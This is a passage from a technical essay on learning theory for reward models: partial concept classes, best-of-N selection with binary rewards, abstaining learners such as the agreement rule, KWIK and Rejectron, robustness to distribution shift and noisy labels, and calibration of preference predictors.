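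Their proof uses results from communication complexity and graph theory, and they acknowledge that it gives little insight into what the class looks like. They suspected that classification with a margin might be a natural example, but left the question open. Cheung and colleagues later showed that even a much stronger kind of learnability does not guarantee a learnable completion. In their example, a learner predicts labels one at a time and sees the correct label after each prediction. It makes at most two mistakes on a sequence of any length, yet every completion of the class has infinite VC dimension.

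Developers can still fill the gaps in any finished predictor with arbitrary scores. The theorem concerns what happens when they instead choose a learnable class of total functions in advance and search it for a good fit. A learner for the difficult class can still output total predictors, but the set of all predictors it might output has infinite VC dimension.

### The one-inclusion graph learner

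Alon and colleagues prove learnability with a method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth developed for total functions. It makes a separate prediction for each new point, using all the training data:

1. Put the new point together with the training points and ignore the labels for now.
2. List every combination of labels that some function in the class gives to all these points, leaving out functions that are undefined on any of them.
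3. Draw each combination as a node, and join two nodes if they differ in the label of just one point. This is the one-inclusion graph.
4. Give each edge a direction, by a rule that does not depend on the training labels.
5. Now use the training labels. They leave either one node, which settles the prediction, or two nodes joined by an edge. In the second case, predict the label at the node to which the edge points.

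Rules that accept responses up to some maximum length can label responses of 100, 200 and 300 words in four ways. Writing 1 for "accept", these are 000, 100, 110 and 111, which form a chain. Suppose every edge points towards the combination with fewer acceptances, and the truth is 110. If the 100-word response is new, the other two labels leave only 110, so the learner predicts correctly. If the 300-word response is new, 110 and 111 remain, and the learner correctly predicts 0. If the 200-word response is new, 100 and 110 remain, and the learner wrongly predicts 0. It therefore makes one error in the three cases.

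The learner errs exactly when an edge leads away from the true node. For a class of VC dimension d, the edges can always be directed so that at most d of them lead away from any node. If each of n points is equally likely to be the new one, the probability of an error is at most d/n. For example, with VC dimension 10 and 999 training examples, the expected error is at most 1%.

The proof also works for partial classes because it uses only the finite list of combinations in step 2, which contains no stars. The learner never has to complete the class on all possible inputs. Alon and colleagues turn a low expected error into a high-probability guarantee by training on several separate batches and using further examples to choose the best resulting predictor.

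The method offers little guidance on computing the answer efficiently, and the graph can be very large. Daskalakis and Golowich (2024), in *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle That Responds "Yes" or "No"?*, give a version that never builds the whole graph. It uses random walks to direct only the edges it needs, and calls a subroutine that checks whether any function in the class fits a given set of labels. The number of calls is polynomial in the sample size, but the required sample size grows roughly with the cube of the VC dimension. The subroutine may also be hard to implement for a neural network.

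### Selecting a good response

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) uses partial concept classes to analyse how to select one response from several candidates. Its rewards are binary, so each response to a prompt is either good (1) or bad (0). This suits tasks where responses can be checked automatically, for example by running a program's tests.

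The true reward function belongs to a known class. For almost every prompt, the reference policy produces a good response with probability at least γ. Each training example consists of a prompt, a slate of k responses from the reference policy, and a label for each response. At test time the learner receives a new prompt with k new responses from the same policy and must pick a good one. A reward class is alignment learnable if, for all positive γ, ε and δ, a finite slate size and a finite number of training prompts are enough for the learner to pick a good response for all but a fraction ε of new prompts, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data.

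A comparison of two responses to the same prompt is defined when exactly one of them is good. If both are good or both are bad, the comparison is undefined, written ⋆. Each reward function therefore determines a partial comparison function.

The alignment dimension of a reward class is the VC dimension of these comparison functions. It is the largest number d for which there are d pairs of responses, each with its prompt, such that however we choose one winner per pair, some reward function in the class makes all the winners good and all the losers bad. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the alignment learnable classes are exactly those with a finite alignment dimension.

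The proof that a finite alignment dimension is necessary resembles the argument of Aouad and colleagues that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Suppose that the class allows every set of winners for d pairs, that a coin toss decides each winner, and that the reference policy produces all 2d responses equally often. (The actual proof also allows several pairs to share a prompt.) A training set of m slates, each with k responses, includes responses from at most mk pairs. If d is at least 4mk², a new slate has no responses from those pairs at least three quarters of the time. In that case the learner has no information about any candidate and picks a bad one half the time, so its average error is at least 3/8. If the alignment dimension is infinite, such a set of pairs exists for any m and k, so no amount of training data is enough.

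### An always-good reply and ERM

Three examples show why more familiar methods can fail even when the alignment dimension is small. In the first, every prompt has two possible responses. One is always good, and the other may be good or bad, with no pattern across prompts. For example, a help desk might either pass a question on to a specialist, which is always acceptable, or send a stock answer, which is acceptable for only some questions.

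The reward class has infinite VC dimension, because the stock answer can be good for any set of questions. Its alignment dimension is 0, because no pair has two responses that could each be the only good one. The learner needs no training data. It chooses the reply that passes the question on whenever that reply is among the candidates. If all the candidates are the stock answer and at least one is good, the stock answer is good.

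Now suppose that the stock answer is bad for every question and that the reference policy produces each reply half the time. ERM selects a reward function that fits the training labels, and one such function marks the stock answer as bad for the training questions and good for all others. If ERM selects this function, both replies to a new question score 1, and the system has to break the tie. At worst, it always sends the stock answer and is wrong on every new question. If it picks at random, it is wrong half the time. A tie-break that favoured passing the question on would succeed, but because of a fact about the class rather than because of the learned reward.

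### A hidden limit and binary scores

ERM might have picked a poor function, so the second example rules out a whole family of methods that learn a binary reward from the training data alone and then pick a response with the highest learned reward. Suppose each question's possible responses have 1 to 101 paragraphs, and each question has its own unknown length limit. Responses within the limit are good, and longer ones are bad.

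The alignment dimension is again 0, because a longer response is never good when a shorter one is bad. If the slate contains a good response, the shortest candidate is good. Choosing the shortest candidate therefore requires no training data either.

To see how a learned binary reward fails, let the limit s for each question be random, with every value from 1 to 100 equally likely. The reference policy produces only responses of s and s + 1 paragraphs, each half the time. Let f(j) be the learned score, 0 or 1, of a j-paragraph response to a question that was not in the training data. If both responses are among the candidates and the system breaks ties at random, it picks the good one with probability

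½ + ½ · (f(s) − f(s + 1)).

When we average this over the 100 values of s, all the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

½ + (f(1) − f(101))/200 ≤ 0.505.

However much data the learner has on other questions, it does barely better than a coin toss. A binary score can separate the two candidates only if it switches from 1 to 0 exactly at the limit, which the learner does not know. (Hanneke and colleagues measure the failure by the share of responses that f labels wrongly, and give a lower bound of one half. The same calculation gives 49.5%, which does not affect their conclusion.)

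The failure depends on the learned reward being binary. A score equal to minus the number of paragraphs succeeds because it always ranks the shorter response first. Hanneke and colleagues note that their example does not rule out real-valued learned rewards, which can encode a ranking, and they leave that case open. Ordinary reward models output real numbers, so the example does not prove that they must fail.

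### One exception and pessimism

Pessimism, or scoring an uncertain response below its estimated reward, solves the example with the hidden limit. In Hanneke and colleagues' version, the learner starts from the version space, the set of reward functions in the class that fit the training data. It removes those that label every candidate in the new slate bad, since the slate very probably contains a good one. It then picks a response that all the remaining functions label good. With hidden limits, any function that labels some candidate good also labels the shortest one good, so the learner picks the shortest.

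The third example adds one exception to the help desk. For a single unknown question, the roles reverse, so the stock answer is certainly good and passing the question on may or may not be. The alignment dimension is now 1, because either reply could be the only good one for any given question, but the stock answer can be the only good reply to at most one question.

Suppose the exceptional question never comes up in training. When a new question arrives with both replies among the candidates, some of the remaining functions classify only the stock answer as bad, while others classify this question as the exception and only the specialist's reply as bad. No candidate is good under every function, so the pessimistic rule selects none of them.

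The problem is still easy, because a learner can pass every question on unless the training data have shown that doing so is bad and the stock answer is good. It then makes a mistake only if the exceptional question is missing from the training data. A large sample will probably include that question if it is common, and if it is rare, the mistake hardly affects the error rate. Under pessimism, an unlikely exception can rule out a choice just as a likely one can.

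### The tournament

The general method learns to compare responses without determining their individual rewards. In training, it picks two responses at random from each slate. It discards the pair if both are good or both are bad, and otherwise records which one is good. It then applies the one-inclusion graph learner to the remaining pairs and combines several of the resulting predictors by majority vote. This produces a total comparator, which selects a winner for any two responses.

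The method can discard many pairs. If 20% of responses are good, only 32% of random pairs are mixed, meaning they contain one good and one bad response. But the comparator only needs to be accurate on mixed pairs. Let η be the maximum permitted probability that a random pair is mixed and the comparator gets it wrong. If less than a fraction η of all pairs are mixed, any comparator meets this target. If mixed pairs are more common, a large enough sample will very probably contain enough of them to learn from.

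At test time, the comparator judges every pair in the slate. The winner of each comparison gets one point, and the method picks a response with the most points, breaking ties at random.

The method picks a good response whenever the slate contains one and the comparator correctly ranks every pair made up of one good and one bad response. To prove this, let G be the number of good responses and B the number of bad ones.

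- Each good response beats all B bad ones, so it has at least B points.
- Each bad response loses to all the good ones. It can beat only the other bad ones, so it has at most B − 1 points.

Every response with the highest score is therefore good. For example, with two good and three bad responses, each good one has at least three points and each bad one has at most two.

The proof makes no assumption about how the comparator ranks two good responses or two bad ones. Its choices on these pairs can be arbitrary or even cyclic, with the first of three bad responses beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first. These choices may affect which good response wins, but they cannot make a bad one win. The comparator can therefore choose a winner for every pair without harm, even though the target comparison is undefined for many of them.

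A single mistake on a mixed pair (one good response and one bad) can put a bad response first. In a slate with one good response and 18 bad ones, the good response normally gets 18 points, one for each bad response it beats. If it loses to a bad response that beats the other 17 bad ones, it gets 17 points and that bad response gets 18.

### How many candidates and how much data

The method can fail because the slate has no good response or because the comparator misjudges a mixed pair. Hanneke and colleagues allow each of these a probability of ε/2. A slate of k responses has no good one with probability at most (1 − γ)ᵏ, which is no more than exp(−γk). It is therefore enough to have

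k ≥ (1/γ) ln(2/ε).

With γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, this is 5 × ln 40, or about 18.4, so 19 candidates are enough. The probability that none of the 19 is good is at most 0.8¹⁹, or about 1.4%.

Nineteen candidates form 171 pairs. To keep the total risk of a misjudged mixed pair below 2.5%, the comparator may get a random pair wrong with a probability of at most 0.025/171, or about 1 in 6,800. The number of training slates that guarantees this is roughly proportional to

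(k²/ε) · (d + ln(1/δ)),

where d is the alignment dimension. In this example k²/ε is 7,220, and the formula leaves out a constant and some logarithmic factors. Hanneke and colleagues do not claim that this number is the smallest possible.

It is easy to guarantee that a real network has the finite dimension the theorem requires, but the guarantee may be useless in practice. A class of 2ⁿ functions cannot shatter more than n points. The network in the earlier example has 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, so its alignment dimension is at most 112 billion, and a training set of that size is infeasible. The actual dimension could be far lower, but the paper gives no estimate for neural networks.

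### Why selection needs less than the reward

In Skalse and colleagues' terms, selecting a good response tolerates a lot of ambiguity in the reward function. In the original help-desk example, the learner cannot determine from any finite amount of data which questions the stock answer is good for, because every question is a separate case. It can still choose correctly whenever at least one candidate is good.

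The comparator also cannot distinguish two good responses from two bad ones, because it picks a winner in both cases. A filter that has to block bad responses needs this distinction, and so does a system that should return ⊥ when every candidate is bad.

In all three examples, a simple class of total comparison functions would have been enough. Passing the question on always beats the stock answer, shorter always beats longer, or the first of these rules holds with at most one exception. ERM over such comparisons would succeed, so the examples are evidence against learning binary rewards, not against ERM itself. However, some reward classes have no such simple class of comparisons. We can turn any partial concept class into a reward class by giving each point two responses. Only the first response is good where the partial function is 0, only the second is good where it is 1, and both are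 good where it is ⋆. Applying this to the difficult class of Alon and colleagues gives a reward class with alignment dimension 1 whose comparisons have no learnable completion, though the one-inclusion graph learner can still learn it.

### Labels, graded rewards and new policies

The theorem assumes labels for every response in each training slate. The tournament method uses only two responses per slate, but it requires information about whether the pair is mixed, because it discards pairs that aren't. Ordinary preference data often lack this information. An annotator forced to choose between two bad responses will pick one, and the label looks the same as one from a mixed pair. Discarding ties does no harm here, unlike in ordinary reward modelling, because the method only has to separate good responses from bad ones.

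The theorem also assumes that the true reward belongs to the known class and that the labels contain no errors. Alon and colleagues' result for imperfect fits suggests that a version with errors may be possible, but Hanneke and colleagues do not prove one. They also leave open what happens when the true rewards are real numbers and the labels record only which of two responses is preferred. One difficulty is defining when the reference policy is good enough, since a fixed line no longer separates good responses from bad ones.

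Part of the argument would still hold in that setting. If the target ranks all responses, we can call the highest-ranked candidates in a slate good and the rest bad. Counting wins as before then shows that a good candidate wins, provided that the comparator never ranks a bad candidate above a good one.

When some responses are incomparable, however, the tournament can pick a response even though a better one is on the slate. In the earlier example, A+ is better than A, but neither can be ranked against B. A comparator that is correct wherever the target is defined might rank A+ above A, A above B, and B above A+. Each response then has one win, so the random tie-break picks A a third of the time. This cannot happen with binary rewards, because the undefined comparisons divide the slate into a good group and a bad group, whereas incomparable responses need not form such groups.

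The guarantee applies only to candidates from the same reference policy that supplied the training data. It covers best-of-N selection but not reinforcement learning, which changes the share of good responses and the kinds of pairs that the comparator compares. If a new policy produced a good response only 1% of the time, 83% of slates of 19 would contain no good response, and the tournament would still pick a winner from each.

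## Guarantees for learners that may say they do not know

A learner that may abstain can choose to answer only when its data determine the answer, whereas the tournament method always picks a winner. The most direct way to do this is the agreement rule, under which the learner answers only when every function in the version space (the candidates that fit the data so far) gives the same answer.

### The agreement rule for a linear reward

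Suppose a response's reward is w₁ times its accuracy plus w₂ times its clarity, with unknown weights, and annotators never err. We describe each pair by its feature difference, the first response's features minus the second's. Annotators have preferred the first response for the differences (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both weights are positive.

For a new pair with difference (1, 1), the reward gap is w₁ + w₂. This is positive for every surviving candidate, so the agreement rule picks the first response. For the difference (1, −1), the gap is w₁ − w₂. This is positive for the weights (2, 1) and negative for (2, 3), and both fit the data, so the rule returns ⊥. A total learner must choose some weights and answer both pairs.

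Another comparison can determine which response is preferred in pairs that nobody has compared. If annotators also prefer the first response when the difference is (2, −1), then 2w₁ exceeds w₂. The difference (3, −1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (2, −1), so its gap must be positive too.

| New pair | Agreement rule after two comparisons | Agreement rule after three | Total learner with weights (2, 1) | Total learner with weights (2, 3) |
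|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | First | First | First | First |
| (3, −1) | ⊥ | First | First | First |
| (1, −1) | ⊥ | ⊥ | First | Second |

In general, error-free comparisons determine a linear preference between a new pair of responses exactly when the pair's difference is a sum of positive multiples of differences already seen, each taken as the preferred response minus the other. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gives an equivalent test that does not require listing the candidates. The learner adds the new pair to the data with one outcome, then with the other, and checks each time whether some linear function still fits. It abstains if both versions fit.

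They also prove that no rule guaranteed never to err can answer more often. If a rule answers where two surviving candidates disagree, the answer contradicts one of them, and that candidate might be the target.

The rule has the same form as the unanimity rule for a user with no fixed rate of exchange between two values, but here the user has a definite rate that further comparisons could reveal.

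### Reliable and useful learning

A learner that abstains on everything never makes a mistake, so a guarantee must also limit abstentions. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) require a polynomial-time learner that is both reliable and "probably almost always useful". It is reliable if its predictor never gives a wrong answer. It is probably almost always useful if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the predictor abstains on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the training distribution.

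The agreement rule meets both demands when the class is small. Suppose the class has K functions, and the learner sees enough examples that every surviving function is wrong on at most ε/K of inputs. The survivors then disagree on at most ε of inputs. An ordinary PAC learner needs only one function with error at most ε. This argument requires roughly K times as many examples, but the learner abstains where an ordinary one might be wrong.

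Rivest and Sloan keep K small by having a teacher break a complicated target into parts and teach one part at a time. Their example is a simplified American tax definition of a dependent, with parts such as "under 19 or in college". The learner keeps a list of surviving candidates for each part. While learning a later part, it discards any example on which the candidates in an earlier list disagree. When the final predictor abstains, the learner can trace this to the part responsible and ask the teacher for more examples of that part. A reward built from separately labelled criteria could use the same scheme if each criterion is a simple function of known attributes and earlier criteria.

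### How often the agreement rule answers

El-Yaniv and Wiener study the answer rate together with the error rate among the answers given. For a finite class F and m error-free examples, the agreement rule makes no errors, and with probability at least 1 − δ its answer rate on the same distribution is at least

1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed share of inputs that the learner answers is about 93%. The standard bound for a total learner, which answers every input using any candidate that fits the data, has ln |F| in place of |F| ln 2 and gives an error rate of at most 0.1%. On these bounds, the developer can choose between a predictor that errs on up to 0.1% of inputs and one that never errs but declines up to 7% of them.

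The gap between |F| and its logarithm does occur for some classes. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 topics is forbidden, and each example shows whether one topic is allowed. Until the forbidden topic comes up, each new allowed topic removes only one candidate, so the agreement rule abstains on every topic it has not seen. A total learner that always guesses "allowed" for unseen topics is wrong about only one topic. For a network with billions of weights, |F| is so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

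The answer rate can be zero when there are infinitely many candidates, however many examples the learner has. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the inputs on two arcs in a plane that bulge towards each other, and the target is a straight line between them. For any new point on an arc, some line between the arcs touches them only at that point. A tiny shift puts the point on the other side of the line without changing any training label, so the agreement rule has to abstain on it. Adding a third feature whose difference is always 1 turns these lines into linear rewards. The class has a VC dimension of only 3, so a learner that always answers does well on the same data.

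If the inputs instead come from a mixture of finitely many normal distributions, the answer rate of the agreement rule for linear functions approaches 100% as data accumulate. But the bound on this rate weakens quickly as the number of features grows, so it is of little use for a network with thousands of features.

As a compromise, a developer can have the learner answer every settled input and a random share of the disputed ones. In the example with 1,000 candidates, answering half of the disputed inputs raises the answer rate from 93% to 96.5% and gives an error bound about half that of a learner that always answers.

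### Learners that ask for the answer

So far the learner has received all its labels in advance. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, let abstention serve as a request for a label. Their model, KWIK for short, works as follows:

1. The environment chooses a target from a known class and then presents inputs one at a time, in whatever way is worst for the learner.
2. The learner either predicts the target's value or returns ⊥.
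3. After ⊥, the learner observes the value, possibly with noise. After a prediction it observes nothing.

A run fails if any prediction is off by more than ε, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of abstentions must stay below a fixed bound, whatever the inputs.

Suppose the target is a weighted sum of d features and abstaining (⊥) reveals its exact value. The learner then abstains at most d times. If it has seen that (1, 1, 1) is worth 3 and (1, 0, 0) is worth 1, it can work out that (0, 1, 1) is worth 2, because that vector is the difference of the other two. It cannot work out the value of (0, 0, 1), so it abstains and observes that value. Each abstention adds a vector that is not a linear combination of the earlier ones, and with d features there can be at most d such vectors.

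Li and colleagues use these numbers as road costs for an agent looking for the lowest-cost route. The weights (1, 1, 1) fit the first two observations, but an agent that trusts them stays on its first route forever, even though another has a lower cost. An agent that provisionally treats unknown costs as zero tries the other route and learns that its cost is lower.

The bound of d depends on the learner observing the size of the reward. Comparisons that reveal only the winner give no such bound, even with two features. In the example of accuracy and clarity, if two responses differ by (1, −t), annotators prefer the first exactly when w₁/w₂ exceeds t. After any finite number of comparisons, the ratio could still lie anywhere in some interval. An adversary can keep choosing a t inside that interval, which makes the agreement rule abstain every time.

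A learner with a finite class H of candidates needs to abstain at most |H| − 1 times, because each abstention rules out at least one candidate. In one of the paper's examples, a bar owner wants to predict fights. The owner knows that one patron starts them and another always stops them, but not who these patrons are. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner needs at most 89 abstentions. Memorising the outcome for each possible group of patrons could take up to 1,024 abstentions.

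Any KWIK learner becomes a total learner if it guesses instead of returning ⊥, and it then makes at most as many mistakes as it would have had abstentions. In the other direction, a KWIK learner can need exponentially more abstentions than a total learner makes mistakes. Suppose that a response is acceptable if it meets every item in some unknown part of a ten-item checklist. A total learner that guesses "unacceptable" when unsure makes at most 11 mistakes. Now suppose that all ten items matter, and that the learner sees responses that each fail a different set of five. The earlier responses were all unacceptable, and each failed at least one of the five items that the new response meets. The data therefore still allow that only those five items matter, which would make the new response acceptable. As a result, the agreement rule abstains on all 252 such responses, while the total learner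 correctly predicts that each is unacceptable.

### Test inputs from another distribution

The bounds on the answer rate assume that test inputs resemble the training data, and the KWIK model requires a label after each abstention. A reward model, however, scores responses from a policy that has moved away from the reference policy, often with no annotator available. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies this harder case. Labelled training examples come from a distribution P, and test inputs come from any other distribution Q or from an adversary. The same target function, from a known class of VC dimension d, labels both the training and test inputs.

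They do not require that the learner never err. They cite a 1990 result by Kivinen that meeting this requirement can take exponentially many examples, even for learning rectangles. Their learner must instead keep both its rate of wrong answers on Q and its rate of refusals on P low. The refusal rate on Q has no fixed limit, because a learner may be right to refuse most of Q. It can exceed the refusal rate on P by at most the total variation distance between the distributions, which is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

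The learner also needs unlabelled test inputs. Suppose responses are good when their length falls in some unknown range, and every training example is bad. The good range could lie in any gap between the training lengths. If the learner refused to answer in every gap, it would refuse nearly everything, and if it always answered "bad", an adversary could cause many errors by choosing test inputs in the good range. A learner that sees the test inputs can refuse to answer only in gaps that contain more than k of them and answer "bad" elsewhere. The good range lies inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most k errors.

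Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of finite VC dimension:

1. Fit a function h to the labelled training data.
2. Look for a rival function that agrees with h on all the training examples but differs from it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, counting only inputs that the algorithm has not yet refused.
3. Refuse every input on which h and the rival differ, and go back to step 2.
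4. Stop when no such rival remains.

Each round adds more than a fraction ε of the test inputs to those refused, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. At the end, the inputs that h still answers wrongly make up at most a fraction ε of the whole test set, because otherwise the target itself would be a rival.

With n training examples and n test inputs, the limits on the error and refusal rates both fall roughly as √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension. For d = 10 and ten million of each, with δ = 0.05, the theorem limits errors on new inputs from Q to 2.3% and refusals on P to 1.2%. With 100,000 of each, the limits are about 20% and 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on the square root for every class. The guarantee also covers the two arcs, where Rejectron answers almost all ordinary inputs given enough data, because it ignores alternative classifiers that would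 change only a few answers.

One experiment with handwritten letters used an adversary that finds one misclassified image of each letter and repeats it thousands of times with tiny changes. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from training data alone when to abstain, abstained on 24% of this test set and misclassified 77% of the rest. Its error rate was only 0.8% when the unusual inputs were capital letters. A simple method that used the unlabelled test images had low error and few needless abstentions on both test sets.

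Policy training resembles the adversary in this model, which may inspect h before choosing the test inputs. Developers can also sample the policy's responses without paying annotators. But the learner must decide what to refuse after seeing those responses. If training continues against the resulting partial predictor, the policy may produce responses the learner did not account for, and the learner must then run the procedure again.

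Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, assign abstention a fixed cost α and a wrong answer a cost of 1. They also start from a fitted function and a batch of unlabelled test inputs. For each test input they choose a probability of abstaining, so as to minimise the average cost under whichever function in the version space would make that cost highest. The learner can calculate this because it knows the test inputs and the version space. The expected cost is at most

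α · TV(P, Q) + (2d log₂ 3n) / n,

where TV is the total variation distance. The second term shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. The improvement is possible because Kalai and Kanade do not bound refusals on P separately.

They also prove a stronger bound for moderate shifts. If no input is more than k times as likely under Q as under P, the first term disappears and the second is multiplied by k. Best-of-N selection meets this condition. Picking the best of 16 responses makes any given response at most 16 times as likely as it was originally, since each draw had the original chance of producing it. For a target that labels single responses good or bad, with d = 10 and n = 10 million, the bound is below 0.1%, so abstention adds little.

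Reinforcement learning can shift the distribution much further. With a small KL coefficient, the factor k can be so large that the bound for moderate shifts is useless. If the policy rarely produces responses that the reference policy would produce, the other bound is close to α, the penalty for refusing everything.

Both methods need a batch of test inputs. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs that arrive one at a time. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) analyses a version of this problem in which an adversary decides in each round whether to corrupt the input, and all uncorrupted inputs come from a fixed distribution. An abstention counts as an error only on an uncorrupted input.

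The learner in the 2026 paper estimates how rich the version space is. In the main case, it abstains if the version space would keep at least 90% of that richness whichever label the new input has. Otherwise, one label would reduce the richness by more than 10%. If the learner predicts the other label and is wrong, the version space loses that much richness, which limits how often the learner can make such mistakes.

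### When the target is outside the class

The guarantees so far assume that the target belongs to the learner's class. If it does not, all the candidates that fit the data can give the same wrong answer. Suppose that the class contains rewards equal to w times the number of words, and that annotators have compared responses of 50 to 300 words and always preferred the longer one. Their true preference rises up to 300 words and then falls. Every positive w fits the data and ranks a 2,000-word response above a 300-word one, so the agreement rule picks the longer response, although the annotators would prefer the shorter one.

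Neither more comparisons in the same range nor unlabelled test inputs would correct this. Rejectron would search the class for another member that fits the training data but gives different predictions for long responses, find none, and answer instead of abstaining. Only a comparison that includes a response of more than 300 words could expose the problem, because there might then be no value of w that fits the data. Annotators may never see such a comparison if the reference policy writes short responses.

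A larger class gives some protection. If it also contains rewards that peak at some length, the candidates make conflicting predictions about the 2,000-word response and the rule abstains. But a larger class lowers the answer rate, and if the class contains all possible preferences, the rule answers only comparisons already in the data. The developer therefore has to decide how much to assume about unseen responses, and cannot test that assumption using comparisons of familiar responses.

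Li and colleagues combine several hypothesis classes in one learner. Suppose the data so far give the value 2 at input 2 and the value 4 at input 8. Exactly one straight line fits, and it predicts 5/3 at input 1. Exactly one function of the form "distance from a fixed point" also fits. Its fixed point is 4, and it predicts 3 at input 1. A learner that considered only lines would answer 5/3. The combined learner abstains because the two predictions differ, observes the true value of 3, and drops the lines. This works if the target is in at least one of the classes. Li and colleagues left open the problem of what to do when it is in none of them.

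Suppose the class is slightly wrong, so that its best function errs on a fraction η of inputs from both the training and the test distributions. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can then guarantee that its error rate on the test distribution and its refusal rate on the training distribution are both below √(η/8), which is 5% for η = 2%. In the word-count example, the best function does far worse on long responses than on short ones, so even the assumption behind this bound fails.

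### What survives noisy comparisons

Annotators' mistakes break the agreement rule in its basic form, because one wrong label can remove the target from the version space. In the first example, suppose the true weights are (2, 1), but the annotator mislabels the pair with difference (1, 0). Every candidate that fits the data then has negative w₁ and positive w₂, and so prefers the second response for the difference (1, −1). The rule gives this wrong answer instead of abstaining. With a 5% error rate, the chance that 1,000 comparisons contain no mistake is about 5 × 10⁻²³. More often, the mistakes contradict one another and no candidate survives.

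Majority votes can remove much of the noise for clear preferences. If 75% of annotators prefer one response, the majority of 15 independent votes is wrong 1.7% of the time. If only 55% prefer it, the majority is wrong 35% of the time. A partial concept class can leave such close pairs undefined, which would avoid the labels that need the most votes to get right.

Rivest and Sloan remark that their method can tolerate a little noise, with a somewhat weaker guarantee. KWIK learning can also handle noise, but it needs many more abstentions. To learn the probability that annotators prefer one response in a single pair to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner needs (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) abstentions. With ε and δ both at 0.05, that is 738 labels for one pair. For a weighted sum of d features observed with random error, the bound grows from d to the order of d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic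 factors. With ten features and ε = 0.1, d³/ε⁴ is ten million, compared with ten in the noiseless case. This theorem does not directly cover Bradley–Terry choices, because their average is a logistic, not linear, function of the reward gap.

Rejectron still works if each label is wrong with probability at most η, for some η below one half, but the number of training examples it needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)². Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a label favors the lower-reward option approaches one half as the two rewards get closer. If labels split 55 to 45 on the closest pairs, the factor is 100, and without a minimum gap between rewards there is no bound. Kalai and Kanade prove a version of the guarantee for linear regression with noisy labels, provided that the expected label is exactly linear in the features. The part of their bound that does not involve abstention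 shrinks only as (log n)/√n.

El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Agnostic Selective Classification* gives a more general guarantee, that an abstaining learner can match the performance of the best function in its class even if that function makes errors. The guarantee needs a Bernstein condition, roughly that functions that perform nearly as well as the best one also give nearly the same answers. The abstention rate then falls towards zero as data accumulate, at a speed that depends on how quickly disagreement shrinks among functions close to the best one. The method requires finding the function with the fewest errors on noisy data, which is computationally hard for many classes. It also inherits the best function's errors, so it does not solve the problem of a class that lacks the true function.

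### Sending uncertain comparisons to annotators

Hanneke and colleagues' 2026 pessimistic selection rule already uses agreement to choose responses, and it has the same weakness as the agreement rule in the checklist example.

*Reliable prediction*, a wiki page on predicting human judgments, proposes relying on a predictor of human answers where its predictions are reliable and gathering training data where they are not. This use is closer to KWIK learning, and the page contrasts it with active learning, in which the learner chooses its own questions. A learner that always picks the most ambiguous question may ask about bizarre cases that teach it little. One remedy is to draw questions only from a realistic source.

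A reward model could follow the KWIK protocol by sending every pair on which it returns ⊥ to an annotator. The policy would supply the pairs, and because the KWIK guarantee covers worst-case inputs, it would hold even as the policy changed in response to the reward model. The obstacle is the number of requests, since the bound for a sum of ten features is already in the millions when labels are noisy, and a neural network is far more flexible. In practice, developers use a few trained networks as a rough substitute for the version space, as Christiano and colleagues did with their ensemble.

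The protocol also assumes that every request produces a value. If an annotator cannot rank two responses, the version space stays the same, and the learner abstains again on the next similar pair. To stop asking, the learner would need to record "cannot compare" as an answer, and its hypothesis class would need to include preferences that leave some pairs unranked.

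## Calibrated probabilities and refusing close comparisons

The learners of the previous section abstain when their data don't determine the answer. A reward model can also abstain when it predicts that annotators would split almost evenly. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a probability, so a developer only has to decide how close to 50% the probability must be for the model to abstain. Researchers call this ambiguity rejection. It can tolerate annotators' mistakes, unlike the basic agreement rule, but it works only if the probabilities are accurate.

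### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A preference predictor is calibrated on a distribution of pairs if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, annotators should prefer the first response in 70% of the pairs where the predictor gives it a 70% chance of being preferred. To measure calibration error, researchers usually sort predictions into bins, take the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

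A perfectly calibrated predictor can be useless. If the two responses in each pair appear in random order, annotators prefer the first one half the time, so a predictor that always outputs 50% is perfectly calibrated. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) therefore reports calibration error but compares predictors using proper scoring rules.

A proper scoring rule is a penalty that is lowest on average when the predictor reports the true probability. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. If the true probability is q, the average penalty is

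q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only when p = q, and the second is noise that no predictor can remove. Suppose that annotators prefer the first response 90% of the time in half of all pairs and 10% of the time in the other half. A predictor that reports these probabilities has a Brier score of 0.09. One that always outputs 50% scores 0.25, although both are calibrated.

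Developers train reward models with the logarithmic loss, which is a proper scoring rule. This is why the reward gap moved towards the log odds of people's choices in the earlier example. The result applies only to differences between scores. Agnihotri and Kapoor used an 8-billion-parameter reward model and read σ(r), for a single response, as the probability that the response was correct. The model predicted 90% where the true rate was 47%, as expected given that comparisons leave the additive constant of the scores undetermined. After they fitted a simple correction on 100 labelled answers, the calibration error fell from 0.455 to 0.073.

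### A price for each refusal

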